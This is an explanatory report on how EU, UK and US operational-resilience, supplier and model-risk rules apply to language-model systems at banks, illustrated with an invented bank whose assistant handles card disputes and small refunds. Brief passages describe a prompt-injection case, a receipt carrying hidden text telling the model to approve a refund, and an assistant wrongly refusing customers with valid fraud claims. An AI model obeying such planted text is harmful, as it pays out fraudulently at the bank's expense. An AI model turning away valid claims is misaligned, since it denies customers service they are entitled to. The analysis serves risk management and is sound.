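# How financial operational resilience rules apply to deployed language model systems in the EU, UK and US

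## What the rules protect and how language models enter a financial firm

Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep delivering important services through disruption and to recover from it. Older banking rules deal mainly with losses, by setting how much capital a bank must hold and how much cash it must keep available. A bank that meets those requirements can still fail its customers if, for example, its payment system stops on payday and they cannot pay their rent. Operational resilience rules cover outages, faulty updates, cyberattacks and supplier failures, and are based on the assumption that some of these will happen whatever the firm does.

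Banks, insurers and investment firms now use large language models in services of this kind. These models are programs that learn to interpret and produce language from very large amounts of text. Regulators wrote most of the resilience rules with ordinary technology in mind. The rules impose three kinds of duty: managing technology risk, managing suppliers and reporting incidents.

Technology risk, which EU law calls ICT risk, is the risk that a failure or compromise of information and communication technology harms a firm's data, operations or services. To manage it, a firm lists its systems and the functions they support, protects them, watches for anomalies, prepares to respond and recover, and learns from what goes wrong. Under EU law, the firm must review this framework at least once a year, and its management body has final responsibility for it.

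A firm must assess a supplier before signing a contract, secure rights to information and audit, and monitor the supplier's performance. For important services, it must also keep an exit plan, a documented and tested way to leave the supplier without disrupting the service. The firm remains responsible for a service it rents, so a bank still answers to its supervisor when the fault lies in another company's data centre.

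Incident reporting rules require a firm to tell its supervisor about serious failures within a deadline. In the EU, firms must report a "major ICT-related incident". The US banking agencies use the term "notification incident" and allow 36 hours. Supervisors want the reports partly because a firm cannot see whether the fault that stopped its own service is also stopping services at other firms.

A single outage can trigger all of these duties at once, but they mostly protect the service and only indirectly the software. If an automated assistant fails and telephone staff can take over its work in time, customers lose a convenience but still have the service. EU law goes somewhat further than UK law because it also sets detailed requirements for the systems and data that support the service.

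### Who makes and enforces the rules

In the EU the central text is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation that has applied directly in every member state since January 2025 and covers twenty kinds of financial firm. Three European supervisory authorities, one each for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets, draft the detailed technical standards, which the European Commission adopts. The three authorities also oversee the technology suppliers they designate as critical. Day-to-day enforcement falls to the European Central Bank (ECB) for the largest euro-area banks and to national authorities, such as Germany's BaFin, for smaller banks, insurers and investment firms. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest yearly review of its banks found technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave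 poor scores to nearly three-quarters. In November 2026 the chair of the ECB's supervisory board told euro-area finance ministers that AI was both a driver of banks' competitiveness and a potential risk to financial stability, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026).

The UK left the EU before DORA existed and built its own regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, writes and enforces resilience rules for banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has parallel rules and examines how the same firms affect their customers, while the Bank itself supervises payment systems and clearing houses. The Treasury decides which suppliers come under direct oversight. A UK firm must identify its important business services, meaning services to outside users that, if disrupted, could cause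 intolerable harm or threaten the firm, the market or financial stability. For each service, it must set an impact tolerance, the maximum disruption it judges tolerable, and be able to stay within it. JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that the Bank and the PRA have made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, which they will pursue through their regular dialogue with firms.

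No single US statute corresponds to DORA. Three federal agencies supervise banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for national banks, the Federal Reserve for holding companies and the state banks that are its members, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for other state banks. State regulators supervise insurers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises securities firms. The banking agencies' incident-notification rule is binding law, but they address suppliers and the risk of relying on faulty models through guidance, which examiners use when judging whether a bank is sound.

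That US guidance has a gap on language models. When the agencies replaced their model-risk guidance in April 2026, they expressly excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, according to Rodríguez Fernández (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*. Regulators have signalled that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must confront the risks anyway. By June 2026, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

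### How far adoption has gone

Financial firms use AI in most of their activities. BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), a non-binding guide to applying DORA to AI, describes credit staff using it to examine annual accounts, fund managers to condense analysts' reports, and insurers to answer product questions, route incoming documents and pay small claims automatically. A firm can also end up using AI without deciding to buy it. An application planned as ordinary software becomes an AI system once it calls an outside model through a programming interface, and BaFin lists detecting these calls as one of the difficulties of testing. Coding assistants also let business departments build complex applications themselves, and DORA applies to these as it does to those built by the IT department.

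The most detailed recent figures come from the UK, where the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The results reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) come from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. Of all respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that the three samples differ. Generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. The closest earlier figure, from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), is that 17% of use cases involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI. The two categories do not match exactly, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap.

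Only the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire answered questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out steps towards a goal and may act on other systems. Of these firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The 80% figure probably overstates use across the industry, because firms with more AI may well have been readier to complete a long questionnaire about it. But even if none of the other 91 respondents had deployed an agent, the 84 firms that had would make up 43% of the sample.

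How much those agents may do matters more for resilience than how many firms have them. DIGIT gives the following breakdown:

| What the agents do | Share of full respondents |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. Automated communication with customers was at 16%, or 34% including planned deployments. For sensitive tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, the figure was at most 9%, even including plans for the coming year.

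Outside suppliers provided 39% of all reported AI systems but 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), citing the Financial Times, adds that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these outside systems, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. Some internal controls also look weak. Of the full respondents, 94% had a firm-wide AI policy, but DIGIT reports that only around half carried out ongoing monitoring, and a similar share carried out periodic reviews. All of these figures are self-reported by the firms.

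Evidence from elsewhere is less detailed. Rodríguez Fernández, citing the ECB, puts AI use among significant euro-area banks at roughly 90%, but that figure covers all kinds of AI. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), uses a survey of financial institutions and authorities to describe an industry moving from classical machine learning towards generative AI and increasingly autonomous agents. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon of what appears to be the same survey, reports that over half of financial firms are experimenting with agents and around 21% are past the pilot stage. Most of that 21% are probably young technology companies rather than established banks. The shift is clear from a comparison with BaFin's older *Digitalisation*, the German regulator's risk outlook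 for 2025, which still described language models as mainly internal assistants with limited use in customer contact.

### An example bank

An invented bank illustrates the duties. It has 2 million clients in two EU states, a subsidiary in the UK and a banking subsidiary in the US. All three businesses use the same assistant to answer customers' questions and handle payment disputes. When a customer does not recognise a card charge, the assistant asks what happened, looks up the transaction and opens a case. It can issue small refunds itself, and staff decide on larger ones. The assistant runs on a single vendor's model, which the bank accesses through a cloud host.

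On the UK survey's scale, this assistant acts within predefined rules, which is fairly common. Talking to customers and paying them money is much less common, so the example is among the more demanding current uses. Because the three businesses share one system, a single failure can concern EU, UK and US supervisors at the same time.

### The layers of an LLM system

An LLM system is a deployed application built on a large language model, together with its prompts, data, connected tools and hosting. BaFin's guide similarly describes an AI system, for the purposes of DORA, as a combination of hardware, software and infrastructure that contains a mathematical model. The guide classes the model itself as a software asset, so it belongs in the firm's technology inventory alongside databases and servers.

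| Layer | In the example bank | Who runs it | Ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Chat window, the bank's standing instructions to the model, filters on questions and answers | The bank | A new release drops an instruction and the assistant quotes an old fee; a filter blocks honest complaints |
| Data and tools | Account records, dispute rules, the function that issues refunds | The bank and its other suppliers | Records arrive late; the refund function pays twice on one request |
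| Model host | The cloud service that runs the model and returns its answers | The cloud provider | A region goes offline; access keys expire; the host rejects requests above the bank's quota |
| Model vendor | The language model and its successive versions | The model's developer | A new version behaves differently; the vendor withdraws the old one |
| Computing hardware | Specialised chips, power, cooling, networks | The host or its subcontractors | Chips run short; a data centre loses power |

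The assistant works only when all five layers work, so small failure rates add up. If each layer works 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the rest, the assistant works 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, of the time. That is about 44 hours of downtime a year, compared with roughly 9 for a single layer. This is only a rough estimate because real layers do not fail independently. A power cut, for example, takes out the host along with the hardware.

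It also leaves out failures that don't interrupt the service. The bank notices within minutes if an assistant stops responding because it cannot reach the host. But if the assistant is reading yesterday's account records, it keeps answering fluently, and the first sign of trouble may be a customer's complaint. The cause is also harder to find than in a system the bank runs alone, because several companies hold the evidence and the bank can directly inspect only its own part.

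The model host and the model vendor may be one company or two. In the example they are two, so the bank pays one company for access to a model made by another, which may be barely aware of the bank.

### What differs from ordinary software

A language model usually generates each piece of its answer by drawing from a set of probabilities. Two customers who describe the same disputed charge in the same words may therefore receive different wording and, occasionally, different decisions. This makes a correct test result weaker evidence of future performance than it is for ordinary software. If the assistant mishandles one dispute in a thousand, a trial of 100 disputes will show no errors about 90% of the time. The bank would need to test around 3,000 disputes without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, and that result would apply only to disputes like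 those tested. BaFin adds that a general-purpose model is harder to test than software with a single purpose. It describes testing a model either by examining the probabilities it assigns to its outputs or by giving it test questions and having a person or another model judge the answers.

Those results hold only for the version that the bank tested. BaFin names unannounced changes to models from outside suppliers as a further difficulty. A bank normally requires an independent review, documented tests and a fallback before anything new goes live, but these controls work only if the bank knows a change is coming. If the vendor alters a model without changing the address the bank uses to reach it, the bank's own records show no change.

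Vendors also retire models. A firm can often keep running software installed on its own machines after the maker's support ends, at some risk, but it can't use a hosted model once the vendor or host switches it off. By that date, which the vendor or host sets, the firm must have moved to a successor, rewritten the instructions it tuned to the old model, and tested the result again.

Computing capacity limits language models more than most business software, because every answer takes a noticeable amount of computing on scarce chips. BaFin describes AI systems as especially sensitive to delay and to limits on computing power. Hosts ration access by quota, and demand tends to peak during disruptions. When a card network fails, the example bank's customers all turn to the assistant in the same hour, as do customers of other banks, whose assistants may use the same host.

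Refusals have no close counterpart in older systems. Vendors train models to decline requests that look harmful, and a customer's truthful account of a fraud, a threat or an illegal purchase can resemble one. The assistant may then turn away a customer with a valid claim. Monitoring tools record the exchange as a success because the request arrived and a well-formed reply went back. A bank that measures only uptime would miss a vendor update that doubled the rate of refusals.

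Agents can act on their errors. If a chatbot misstates the refund policy, staff can correct the information, but the example bank's assistant can pay a refund by mistake, and may do so thousands of times before anyone checks. A limit on each payment caps the cost of one mistake but not the number of mistakes. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, cites recent incidents that showed how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of interacting agents.

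### Attackers' AI and the firm's own

Official statements in 2026 often discuss AI-enabled attacks on financial firms by criminals and hostile states together with firms' dependence on AI in their own services. These two issues call for different remedies.

Much of the year's official concern was about attackers. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026), the three bodies said in May that frontier models, the most advanced ones, could already outperform a skilled practitioner in cyber tasks, and do so faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. They called on firms to strengthen protection, detection, containment and response. In November UK regulators published non-binding practices, saying that AI is shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is used in an attack, according to Financial News'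 *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). Firms are worried too, and in the UK survey 57% rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyber threats as high or severe, while 80% did so for the next one to three years.

That same month, the ECB covered the subjects in separate articles published two days apart. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026) covers AI and cyber risk, and *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) covers adoption. On adoption, EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports the ECB's finding that firms can face shared risks from the same technology even when they use it for different tasks. The Bank of England discusses the subjects together in its November report, stating that advancing AI raises cyber and operational risk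 and also ties firms more closely to common technologies and providers.

Rodríguez Fernández separates the risk that banks create through their own AI from the shocks that attackers' AI inflicts on them, but there is a reason to consider them together, since banks and attackers can use the same frontier model. The two still need different responses, because faster patching helps against attacks but not when a vendor retires the model a bank relies on, which calls for an exit plan. Malicious acts made up a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks, and around one in five incidents began at an outside provider, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Those counts cover technology suppliers of every kind, so they are weak evidence about model vendors in particular.

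The question of how resilience rules apply to a deployed LLM system concerns the firm's dependence on that system, including its exposure to some attacks. Suppose a fraudster uploads a receipt to the example bank's assistant with hidden text telling the model to approve the refund. The weakness is in the bank's own LLM system, and the bank must manage it whether the fraudster wrote the text by hand or used a model to write it. By contrast, a criminal who uses AI to find a flaw in the bank's login page is not attacking the assistant, and the bank would have to fix that flaw even if it had never deployed an assistant.

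## Deciding which rules an LLM system falls under

A firm has to decide the legal type of each LLM system, and this type determines the applicable rulebooks. The system may be technology the firm uses, a service it buys, an outsourcing arrangement, a "model" under the model-risk rules, or several of these at once. The firm also has to decide whether the system supports work important enough to trigger the stricter duties in those rulebooks.

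### ICT assets and ICT services in the EU

DORA's widest category is the network and information system, a term Article 3 borrows from NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. It covers any device or group of connected devices that, following a program, "carry out automatic processing of digital data", along with the data they hold for that purpose. The definition doesn't depend on how the program works, so it includes systems that run language models. An ICT asset is any software or hardware in the network and information systems that the firm uses. Because the test is use, not ownership, a firm can't leave out a system just because it runs on someone else's machines.

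In its December 2025 guide, BaFin reaches the same result by starting from the definition of an AI system in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It treats every such system as a kind of network and information system under DORA. The model (which counts as software), the training data and the software libraries all become assets that the firm must identify, classify and document. Whether the system is high-risk under the AI Act is a separate question, and that classification brings its own duties.

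BaFin deliberately does not consider how autonomous or adaptable a system is, the model's mathematical method, the data used, or how the developer built and validated the model. It describes hallucinations (convincing but false statements) as a problem not directly related to ICT. It also points out that DORA protects data integrity but has no rules on other aspects of data quality, such as whether the data are complete or representative.

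On this reading, the example bank has an ICT problem if its refund function pays twice or an intruder alters the dispute rules. If the assistant reads the correct rules but misstates them, the error falls largely outside the guide. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because a customer who receives a wrong answer cannot tell whether the model generated the error or read an outdated record, and the bank may need days to find out. BaFin does not apply the distinction strictly, since its examples of risk treatment include monitoring for model drift, a gradual change in how well a model performs.

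BaFin's guide sets no supervisory expectations. It is meant mainly for banks and insurers under DORA's full risk-management framework and does not analyse the simplified framework for certain smaller firms. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) concludes that firms must fully embed AI systems in their existing governance, testing and supplier frameworks. This overstates the guide's authority, but the conclusion is right because DORA's own definitions are binding. A German bank could replace many of BaFin's suggested measures with others, but it could not argue that its language model is outside DORA.

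A bank that buys access to a hosted model is also buying an ICT service, which DORA defines as a digital or data service that reaches at least one user, internal or external, through ICT systems and "on an ongoing basis". The host delivers a digital service over a network, the bank's staff and customers use it, and the arrangement continues from month to month. A one-off purchase, such as downloading a model without a support contract, is excluded because it is not "on an ongoing basis". Companies in the same group can also be providers, so if the example bank's EU parent runs the assistant for another EU firm in the group, the parent supplies that firm with an ICT service.

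One system can therefore fall into several categories. The bank's chat application is an ICT asset, and the hosted model behind it is both a software asset and part of a bought-in service. A firm that records only the asset may neglect its duties towards the supplier. If it records only the service, it may assume the supplier is responsible for the system and leave the system out of its own testing and recovery plans.

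Outsourcing, the older category in EU banking rules, has mattered less for technology since DORA took effect. In July 2025 the European Banking Authority proposed limiting its third-party guidelines to non-ICT services. Outsourcing still matters when a bank hands over a whole task. If the example bank hired a company to handle disputes, and that company used a language model, the bank would be outsourcing a process and would also have to check whether the contract included an ICT service.

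### Outsourcing and model risk in the UK

The UK has no direct equivalent of DORA's term "ICT service". The PRA's rulebook defines outsourcing as an arrangement in which a supplier performs a process, service or activity "which would otherwise be undertaken by the firm itself". Whether a hosted language model fits this definition is debatable. Without the model, the bank would have employed people to read customers' messages, which suggests outsourcing. But the bank would hardly have trained its own language model, and the bank's application, not the host, opens the case and pays the refund.

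In SS2/21, its 2021 supervisory statement on outsourcing, the PRA lists off-the-shelf machine-learning models and open-source software among the purchases that may fall outside the definition of outsourcing. That description suits a model the bank downloads better than one it rents. Falling outside the definition has limited benefit, because the PRA still expects firms to assess every third-party arrangement for materiality. If an arrangement is material but is not outsourcing, the firm's controls should be as strong as those for material outsourcing. The PRA also does not accept that buying from a group company is inherently safer, so if the EU parent runs the assistant, the UK subsidiary has to assess its parent as a supplier.

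Model-risk rules address a different danger, that a firm will make bad decisions because it relies on a model that is wrong or misuses one. The PRA's statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and covers much of what BaFin leaves out. It defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into output, and it expressly allows both input and output to be qualitative. A language model computes probabilities from text and produces text, so it clearly fits the definition. A bank that applies SS1/23 must list the model, grade it by importance and complexity, and have it independently validated, even if a vendor built it.

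SS1/23 applies to far fewer firms than the resilience rules. It covers banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, and only those with the PRA's permission to calculate capital requirements using their own internal models. It does not cover insurers. If the example bank's UK subsidiary uses the standard formulas for capital, SS1/23 does not apply to its assistant, although it would apply to an identical assistant at a larger competitor with that permission. Because the permission concerns capital calculations, a firm's technology staff may not know whether the firm has it.

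### The US exclusion of generative AI

US model-risk guidance began with SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. It defined a model as a quantitative method that processes input data into "quantitative estimates". This left it unclear whether language models qualified, because they calculate probabilities internally but give the user text. In a 2021 handbook booklet for examiners, the OCC noted that AI does not always produce quantitative output and asked banks to match their controls to the risk of the function, whether or not they called the tool a model.

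The agencies replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. They withdrew the 2011 guidance, the OCC's booklet, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers only a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that produces quantitative estimates, and it excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models remain in scope. The footnote adds that a bank's risk management and governance practices should still guide its controls for any tool the document does not cover.

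The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that the footnote does not exempt banks from risk management, since the general expectations for banks still apply. That reading follows from the wording, but banks lose specific guidance on how to validate and monitor this kind of model. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves, especially about agents.

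The exclusion also depends on the technology rather than its use, which produces odd results. If a bank uses a language model to estimate the probability that a borrower will default, the footnote excludes it, even though model-risk guidance was written for quantitative estimates that feed decisions like this. A conventional statistical formula doing the same job stays in scope. Likewise, the example bank's assistant could be excluded while a conventional fraud-scoring model that it uses before each refund is covered.

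Being in scope now has weaker consequences than it did. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, states that failing to follow the guidance will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, and that the guidance should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They also announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned, and noted that international approaches to model and AI risk were diverging.

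On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the name that a recent executive order gives to AI in general. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks may classify each use by its possible consequences, how much authority they give the system and the degree of human oversight. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent able to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text.

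The framework creates no requirements, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A sensible bank will probably do so anyway, since its examiner may use the framework. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises one component as finding that certain model-risk principles "may be instructive" for these systems, so part of what the agencies removed in April has returned as a suggestion.

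State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, usually alongside a federal agency other than the OCC. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that in September the state agencies' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. The questions the example bank's US subsidiary faces therefore depend on whether it has a national or a state charter.

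### Whether the system supports something critical

In all three jurisdictions, a language model becomes subject to stricter duties only because of what a firm does with it.

Under DORA, a function is critical or important if its disruption would "materially impair" the firm's financial performance or the soundness or continuity of its services, or if its failure would materially impair the firm's compliance with its licence or with other financial services law. The compliance condition probably covers even dispute handling, which earns no money. EU payments law generally requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after the customer reports it, and a bank that can't process disputes will soon miss that deadline.

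After classifying the function, the firm must decide whether the system supports it. DORA sets no minimum share of the work that a system must do to count as support. In the register of information, the inventory of technology contracts that each EU firm submits, the firm rates how heavily a critical function relies on each service, from "not significant" to "full". A firm can therefore record that a service supports a critical function only slightly, which is more accurate than leaving the support out.

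A UK firm lists its important business services and then maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information needed to deliver each one. An internal system cannot be on the list, but the firm maps it if a listed service depends on it. Deciding what is "needed" takes judgement. If a bank's telephone staff could take over all of an LLM assistant's work within the impact tolerance, the bank could argue that the service does not need the assistant.

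The US test appears in the agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) summarises critical activities as those that could expose the bank to significant risk if the supplier fails, or could significantly affect customers or the bank's finances. In September 2026 the agencies proposed to drop this category and focus on "higher-risk" relationships. A relationship would qualify if its disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law, or if its disruption is reasonably likely and could materially harm the bank's financial condition.

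The proposal has no separate test for harm to customers. Suppose the example bank's assistant is down for two days and thousands of customers cannot get answers, but the bank misses no legal deadline and loses little money. The 2023 guidance would probably treat the relationship as supporting a critical activity because of the effect on customers, but under the proposal it might not be higher-risk. Morrison Foerster expects many relationships that banks now call critical to meet the new definition. That seems right for dispute handling, because US law sets deadlines for investigating reported errors. The 2023 guidance remains in place. Comments on the proposal are open until 16 December, and the agencies plan to withdraw the guidance only once the new text is final, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

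### Four systems compared

The example bank's customer assistant is the clearest case for strict treatment. Suppose customers report 2,000 disputed charges a day, 1,600 through the assistant and 400 to telephone staff. If the staff can handle at most 900 a day when the assistant fails, 1,100 customers a day cannot report a charge, and the backlog reaches 3,300 after three days. Telephone staff are only a partial substitute, so the bank should classify the assistant as supporting a critical function. A less noticeable failure could put the bank in breach of the law sooner. If the assistant accepts a customer's report but never opens a case, the refund deadline is already running because the customer has told the bank.

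An AI feature inside existing office software is harder to notice because the firm signs no new contract and the feature may be on by default. BaFin observes that standard software may call an AI assistant without the user's knowledge, and that data can then leave the firm's own closed-off area of the cloud. The feature is part of an ICT service the firm already buys, but it may involve a new subcontractor or a new use of data. Drafting emails and summarising meetings are rarely critical, but that changes if the disputes team comes to depend on the feature to write its decisions. The original contract may also be marked as critical already because the bank needs email to operate. The new feature is then treated as critical too, although nobody has assessed it.

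A firm may have no agreement with the supplier of a public chatbot. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a free service has usually accepted the terms personally. If the bank approves such use, it should treat the chatbot as an ICT service under DORA, because the chatbot is hard to distinguish from any other ongoing digital service. If the bank has not approved it, the chatbot is unlikely to appear in the register, which is built from the firm's contracts, but the bank still has to protect the data and detect the leak. The 2023 US guidance is more explicit that a third-party relationship can exist without a contract or payment. Unapproved use can also hide a dependence. If half the disputes team quietly relies on the chatbot, the team will slow down when it fails, and the bank's records won't show why.

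An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. If the example bank ran such a model on its own hardware, it would have an ICT asset but usually no ICT service for the model itself. BaFin notes that a firm in this position has full control but also carries all the risks of development, operation and maintenance. If the bank ran the model in a rented cloud instead, the supplier rules would apply to its arrangement with the cloud provider. Dispute handling is equally important in both cases, so moving the assistant in-house would remove some of the bank's duties concerning suppliers but none of its duties to keep the service running.

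US banks that run a language model in-house take on the most technical responsibility but have the least specific guidance, apart from their examiners' questions. The model-risk guidance excludes these systems because they are generative, and little of the third-party guidance applies when the developer has only published the model file.

| System | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer assistant on a hosted model | ICT asset and ICT service; probably supports a critical or important function, so the stricter supplier and continuity duties apply | Material third-party arrangement, arguably outsourcing; a model where SS1/23 applies; the bank maps it to an important business service | Outside model-risk guidance; third-party relationship probably supporting a critical activity, so closer oversight |
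| AI feature in office software | Change to an existing ICT service; basic duties unless a critical function comes to rely on it | Existing arrangement to reassess; a model where SS1/23 applies, usually in a low grade | Outside model-risk guidance; existing relationship to reassess, seldom critical |
| Staff using a public chatbot | ICT service if approved; if not, a data-protection and detection problem that the register is likely to miss | Third-party arrangement if approved; otherwise mainly a failure of internal control | Possible third-party relationship even without a contract or payment |
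| Open-weight model run in-house | ICT asset; usually no ICT service for the model itself; criticality unchanged | Usually not outsourcing; a model where SS1/23 applies, with validation by the bank | Outside model-risk guidance and mostly outside third-party guidance; general risk management applies |

### Where firms misclassify

A firm can easily misclassify a system by rating the product instead of the work it does. It may give anything called a "chatbot" or "pilot" a low rating because the name sounds minor, but a pilot that handles real disputes for a tenth of the example bank's customers affects 200,000 people. Rating systems by technical complexity is also a mistake. In the OCC's comparison of a simple agent with a sophisticated drafting tool, it would wrongly give the drafting tool the higher rating.

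Firms can also overestimate human review. BaFin accepts that assistants need fewer controls when people fully supervise them and they play no part in decisions, but an employee's approval does not always amount to supervision. Someone who approves 300 drafted decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which is enough to catch an obvious error but rarely enough to check the account history. Review also does not protect against an outage. If the bank has cut the team to the size needed to approve drafts, the remaining staff cannot write all the decisions themselves when the model is unavailable.

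Classifications also go out of date. The example bank's assistant might begin by answering questions about opening hours, then gain access to account records, and a year later receive the refund function. The vendor, contract and model could all stay the same, so a bank that reviews only new purchases would never reassess the assistant. According to Morrison Foerster, the practices in the OCC's framework include assessing each use before deployment and again after material changes, with attention to what the system is permitted to do and whether its actions can be reversed.

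In an international group, one office may classify the system for every business. Suppose the example bank's US office decides that the assistant is not a "model" and the bank copies that answer into its UK inventory. A subsidiary covered by SS1/23 will then skip validation it is supposed to carry out. Copying the UK answer to the US business does less harm, but could lead that business to claim compliance with guidance that does not cover the system. The group can share facts about the assistant, such as what it does, whose model it uses and how many disputes it handles, but each business has to apply its own definitions to those facts.

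Some firms may respond by calling everything critical. Under DORA, that label requires stronger contract terms, continuity tests and an exit plan for each service, so a bank that works on an exit plan for the tool that summarises meetings has less effort left for the assistant that pays refunds. The proposed US guidance would instead let banks decide not to keep extensive inventories of low-risk relationships. However, a routine update can add a language model to an unlisted office tool, and a bank that keeps no record of the tool has no entry to reassess.

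## Running an LLM system within the resilience rules

Once a firm has classified an LLM system, it has to test, run, change and eventually switch off the system. In the EU, DORA sets the duties for each of these stages, and a technical standard adopted in 2024 lists what each procedure must contain. A bank has to work out how both apply to a model it rents. UK regulators instead require each firm to decide how much disruption is tolerable, and mostly leave the technical means to the firm.

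### Before release

Article 4 of the technical standard requires a record of each ICT asset's owner and location, the business functions it supports, its recovery objectives, its exposure to the internet, its links to other assets and the date when the supplier's support ends. For a hosted model, that date would naturally be the day the vendor retires it. The example bank would list the model version, the dispute rules, the filters and the refund function separately, because each can change while the others stay the same. It should also list its standing instructions to the model, even though they are ordinary prose, because changing one sentence can change who gets a refund.

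Articles 20 and 21 require systems as well as people to have their own identity, and each account may have only the access it needs. The bank must therefore restrict the assistant's account. The safest design is for the software around the model to supply only the records of the customer who has logged in. Telling the model to ignore other customers' records is much weaker protection, because a cleverly worded message may override the instruction.

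Article 21 also requires firms to prevent combinations of access rights that could be used to bypass controls. A bank would rarely let one employee open a dispute, decide it and pay the refund, but the assistant does all three for small refunds. A daily limit on total refunds and a separate program that looks for earlier refunds of the same charge can partly replace the check a second employee would provide. The bank must review access rights at least every six months for systems that support critical functions. It should also review the assistant's rights whenever developers give it a new tool, since they can do so in an afternoon.

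Article 16 requires tests before first use and after maintenance to verify that new systems are "adequate to perform as intended". It also requires source code reviews. The bank can review the code of its own application but not of a hosted model, so it has to test the model's behaviour instead. BaFin suggests simulated attacks, overload tests and tests on unusual data. For bought-in systems, it suggests involving the maker or obtaining evidence of the maker's own tests.

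Realistic test data are hard to obtain. Firms must normally anonymise, pseudonymise or randomise production data before storing it in test environments, though they can approve temporary exceptions for specific occasions. Removing the names, places and amounts from a customer's account of a fraud can also remove what made the case difficult.

### In operation and at retirement

The standard requires firms to log access, changes, capacity and system activity, and to protect the logs from tampering. For AI systems, BaFin recommends a complete record of decisions and model versions, depending on how critical the system is and what data-protection law allows. If a customer complains that the assistant refused a €60 refund, the bank needs to know which model version and instructions were in use, which records the assistant read and which tools it called. Firms must also synchronise their systems'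 clocks, which makes it easier to match the bank's log with the host's.

DORA requires firms to set alert thresholds for detecting anomalies, and the standard also requires them to analyse problems that users report. The example bank could track the refusal rate, the average refund and the share of conversations passed to staff. It should also compare the number of customers told that a case was opened with the number of cases actually opened.

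Monitoring must continue even if nobody changes the model. Baker Tilly's *ICT risks when using AI* (2026), an audit firm's summary of the BaFin guide, distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes. A new scam might bring in unfamiliar kinds of disputes, and a change in card rules might make last year's correct answer wrong. Baker Tilly says that BaFin requires continuous drift monitoring, but BaFin's guide gives it only as an example of the risk measures that firms must document and review.

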